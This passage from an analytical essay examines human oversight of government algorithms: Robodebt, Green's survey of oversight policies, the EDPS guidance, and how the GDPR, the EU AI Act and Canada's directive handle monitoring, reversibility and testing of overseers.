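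The government began a public consultation on the general framework in November 2024, but neither the framework nor a dedicated auditor appears to have been established in law by early December 2026.

The missing parts would have mattered more in Robodebt than the privacy notice. A notice could have told recipients that a computer compared their reported income with tax records but left out the averaging, which an expert with access to the rules would have seen immediately.

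The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme directly addressed reversibility when it recommended that the benefits agency not start or continue collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the agency has express legal authority to do so. The government accepted the recommendation, but its response promised fairer debt recovery in general terms and did not specifically commit to this pause.

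### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts about human oversight of government algorithms. He found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. They include laws in Kenya, Brazil and South Africa.
- Fourteen emphasize that people keep their discretion. Ten of these concern American risk-assessment tools for criminal justice and child welfare.
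- Seven ask for "meaningful" oversight. The overseer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on it.

Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. He accepts that child welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many errors, but regards this as an exception.

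Second, Green argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS, despite worries about errors and bias, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that is not allowed to change any.

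The promise of human oversight also affects who gets blamed. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to give them that system.

### Justify the system first

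Green would make an agency prove its case before it adopts an algorithm for important decisions. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. He would ban police facial recognition, for instance, because better accuracy would not make it just. For other uses, the human role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
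|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

In cells marked "mainly or only people", the algorithm may play a part only if rigorous research shows that it helps. Checking a bus-pass applicant's age needs almost no discretion, so a reliable program could do it alone. Deciding when a frail patient can go home needs a lot of discretion, so a clinician should decide, and should see an algorithm's prediction only if tests show that it improves the decision.

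If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency would have to test the combination. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find problems, followed by experiments with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring their work after launch, for example by comparing override rates across racial groups.

Finally, the agency would have to publish its case and get democratic approval. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. This makes senior officials, rather than the person who clicks "approve", answer for the choice of system.

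### How strong is the case against oversight?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) largely agrees with Green. It warns that human oversight cannot repair a system that is scientifically unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and it supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. But it gives more attention than Green does to improving oversight. Its 2025 guide builds on the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues and makes organizations and providers mainly responsible for meeting them.

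The ability to override a system is of little use if managers discourage people from using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they would get. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The EDPS therefore wants organizations to give overseers enough time, show them real system failures during training, and protect them from reprisals when they disagree with the software.

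It also recommends regular outside audits of the people as well as the software. One such audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases. As with SCHUFA, this figure is ambiguous unless an auditor also examines cases where the tool was wrong.

It also suggests "institutionalised distrust", Johann Laux's idea that organizations should not assume overseers are competent and impartial. An organization would instead justify its system in public, rotate supervisors, involve several people in decisions, limit each body's powers, allow challenges in court, and publish tests of how well the oversight works. Rotation and publication would help with the Polish problem by making it easier to discover a manager who forbids overrides.

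The guide does not interpret the law, so nobody has to follow it. It calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, which implies that organizations do not yet have them.

Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, which is roughly case review. His evidence therefore has little bearing on an auditor who studies a thousand decisions, or an engineer who can restore a deleted database. Ten of the 41 documents in his survey come from two kinds of controversial American tool, so the proportions do not describe laws in general.

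Green's preference for human decisions when the evidence is mixed is harder to defend. The Dutch official who refused a student a grant for owning a car was also an untested decision-maker. If a city must prove that software with a human reviewer works, it should compare the results with its officials' own record, including their biases. Otherwise the extra burden could keep a bad manual process in place. Green does ask whether an algorithm improves human decisions, and that comparison would answer the objection if agencies measured decisions made both with and without the algorithm.

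### What the laws leave to choice

The laws cover monitoring much better than reversibility or staged handover:

| | GDPR | EU AI Act, once it applies | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Implied by duties to assess and review risks | Required of providers and deployers, with automatic logs | Required on a schedule |
| Reversibility | People can contest many automated decisions | Overseers can reverse an output, but its effects may be permanent | Affects the level of human involvement |
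| Staged handover | Not required | A safe stop, but no steps between stages | Backup plans for higher-impact systems |
| Test of whether overseers catch errors | Not required | Not explicit | Not explicit |

Under the GDPR, an organization that corrects personal data must normally tell everyone it sent the data to. The council that wrongly recorded a tenant's debt would therefore have to notify the collection company. This rule is useful for repair, although it is not part of the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions.

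The AI Act requires reversibility most clearly in trials. When a provider tests a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it, people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The 2026 changes extended such trials to AI in more kinds of product. After the trial, the Act requires that people be able to override the system, but a recruiter who overrides a ranking in March, for example, cannot undo rejection letters sent in February. The Act also doesn't require providers to start with a small share of cases.

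Deployers will have to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. A benefits office would then have to go back a stage, but Article 26 does not require it to keep enough trained staff to decide claims by hand. Canada's requirement for backup plans comes closer, though an office can have a plan that nobody has practised.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a test of oversight. Providers must test high-risk systems and show that people can oversee them "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that users notice errors. Public bodies and some companies must describe their oversight arrangements before using certain systems, but a description can be accurate even if the overseers miss most mistakes. Providers also assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists.

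The European Union can still make this stricter. The Commission must still issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to ask deployers to plant known errors and report how many their staff catch. A provider's laboratory test cannot replace this test of deployers' staff, because the provider does not know whether a city will give each official 20 or 200 cases a day.
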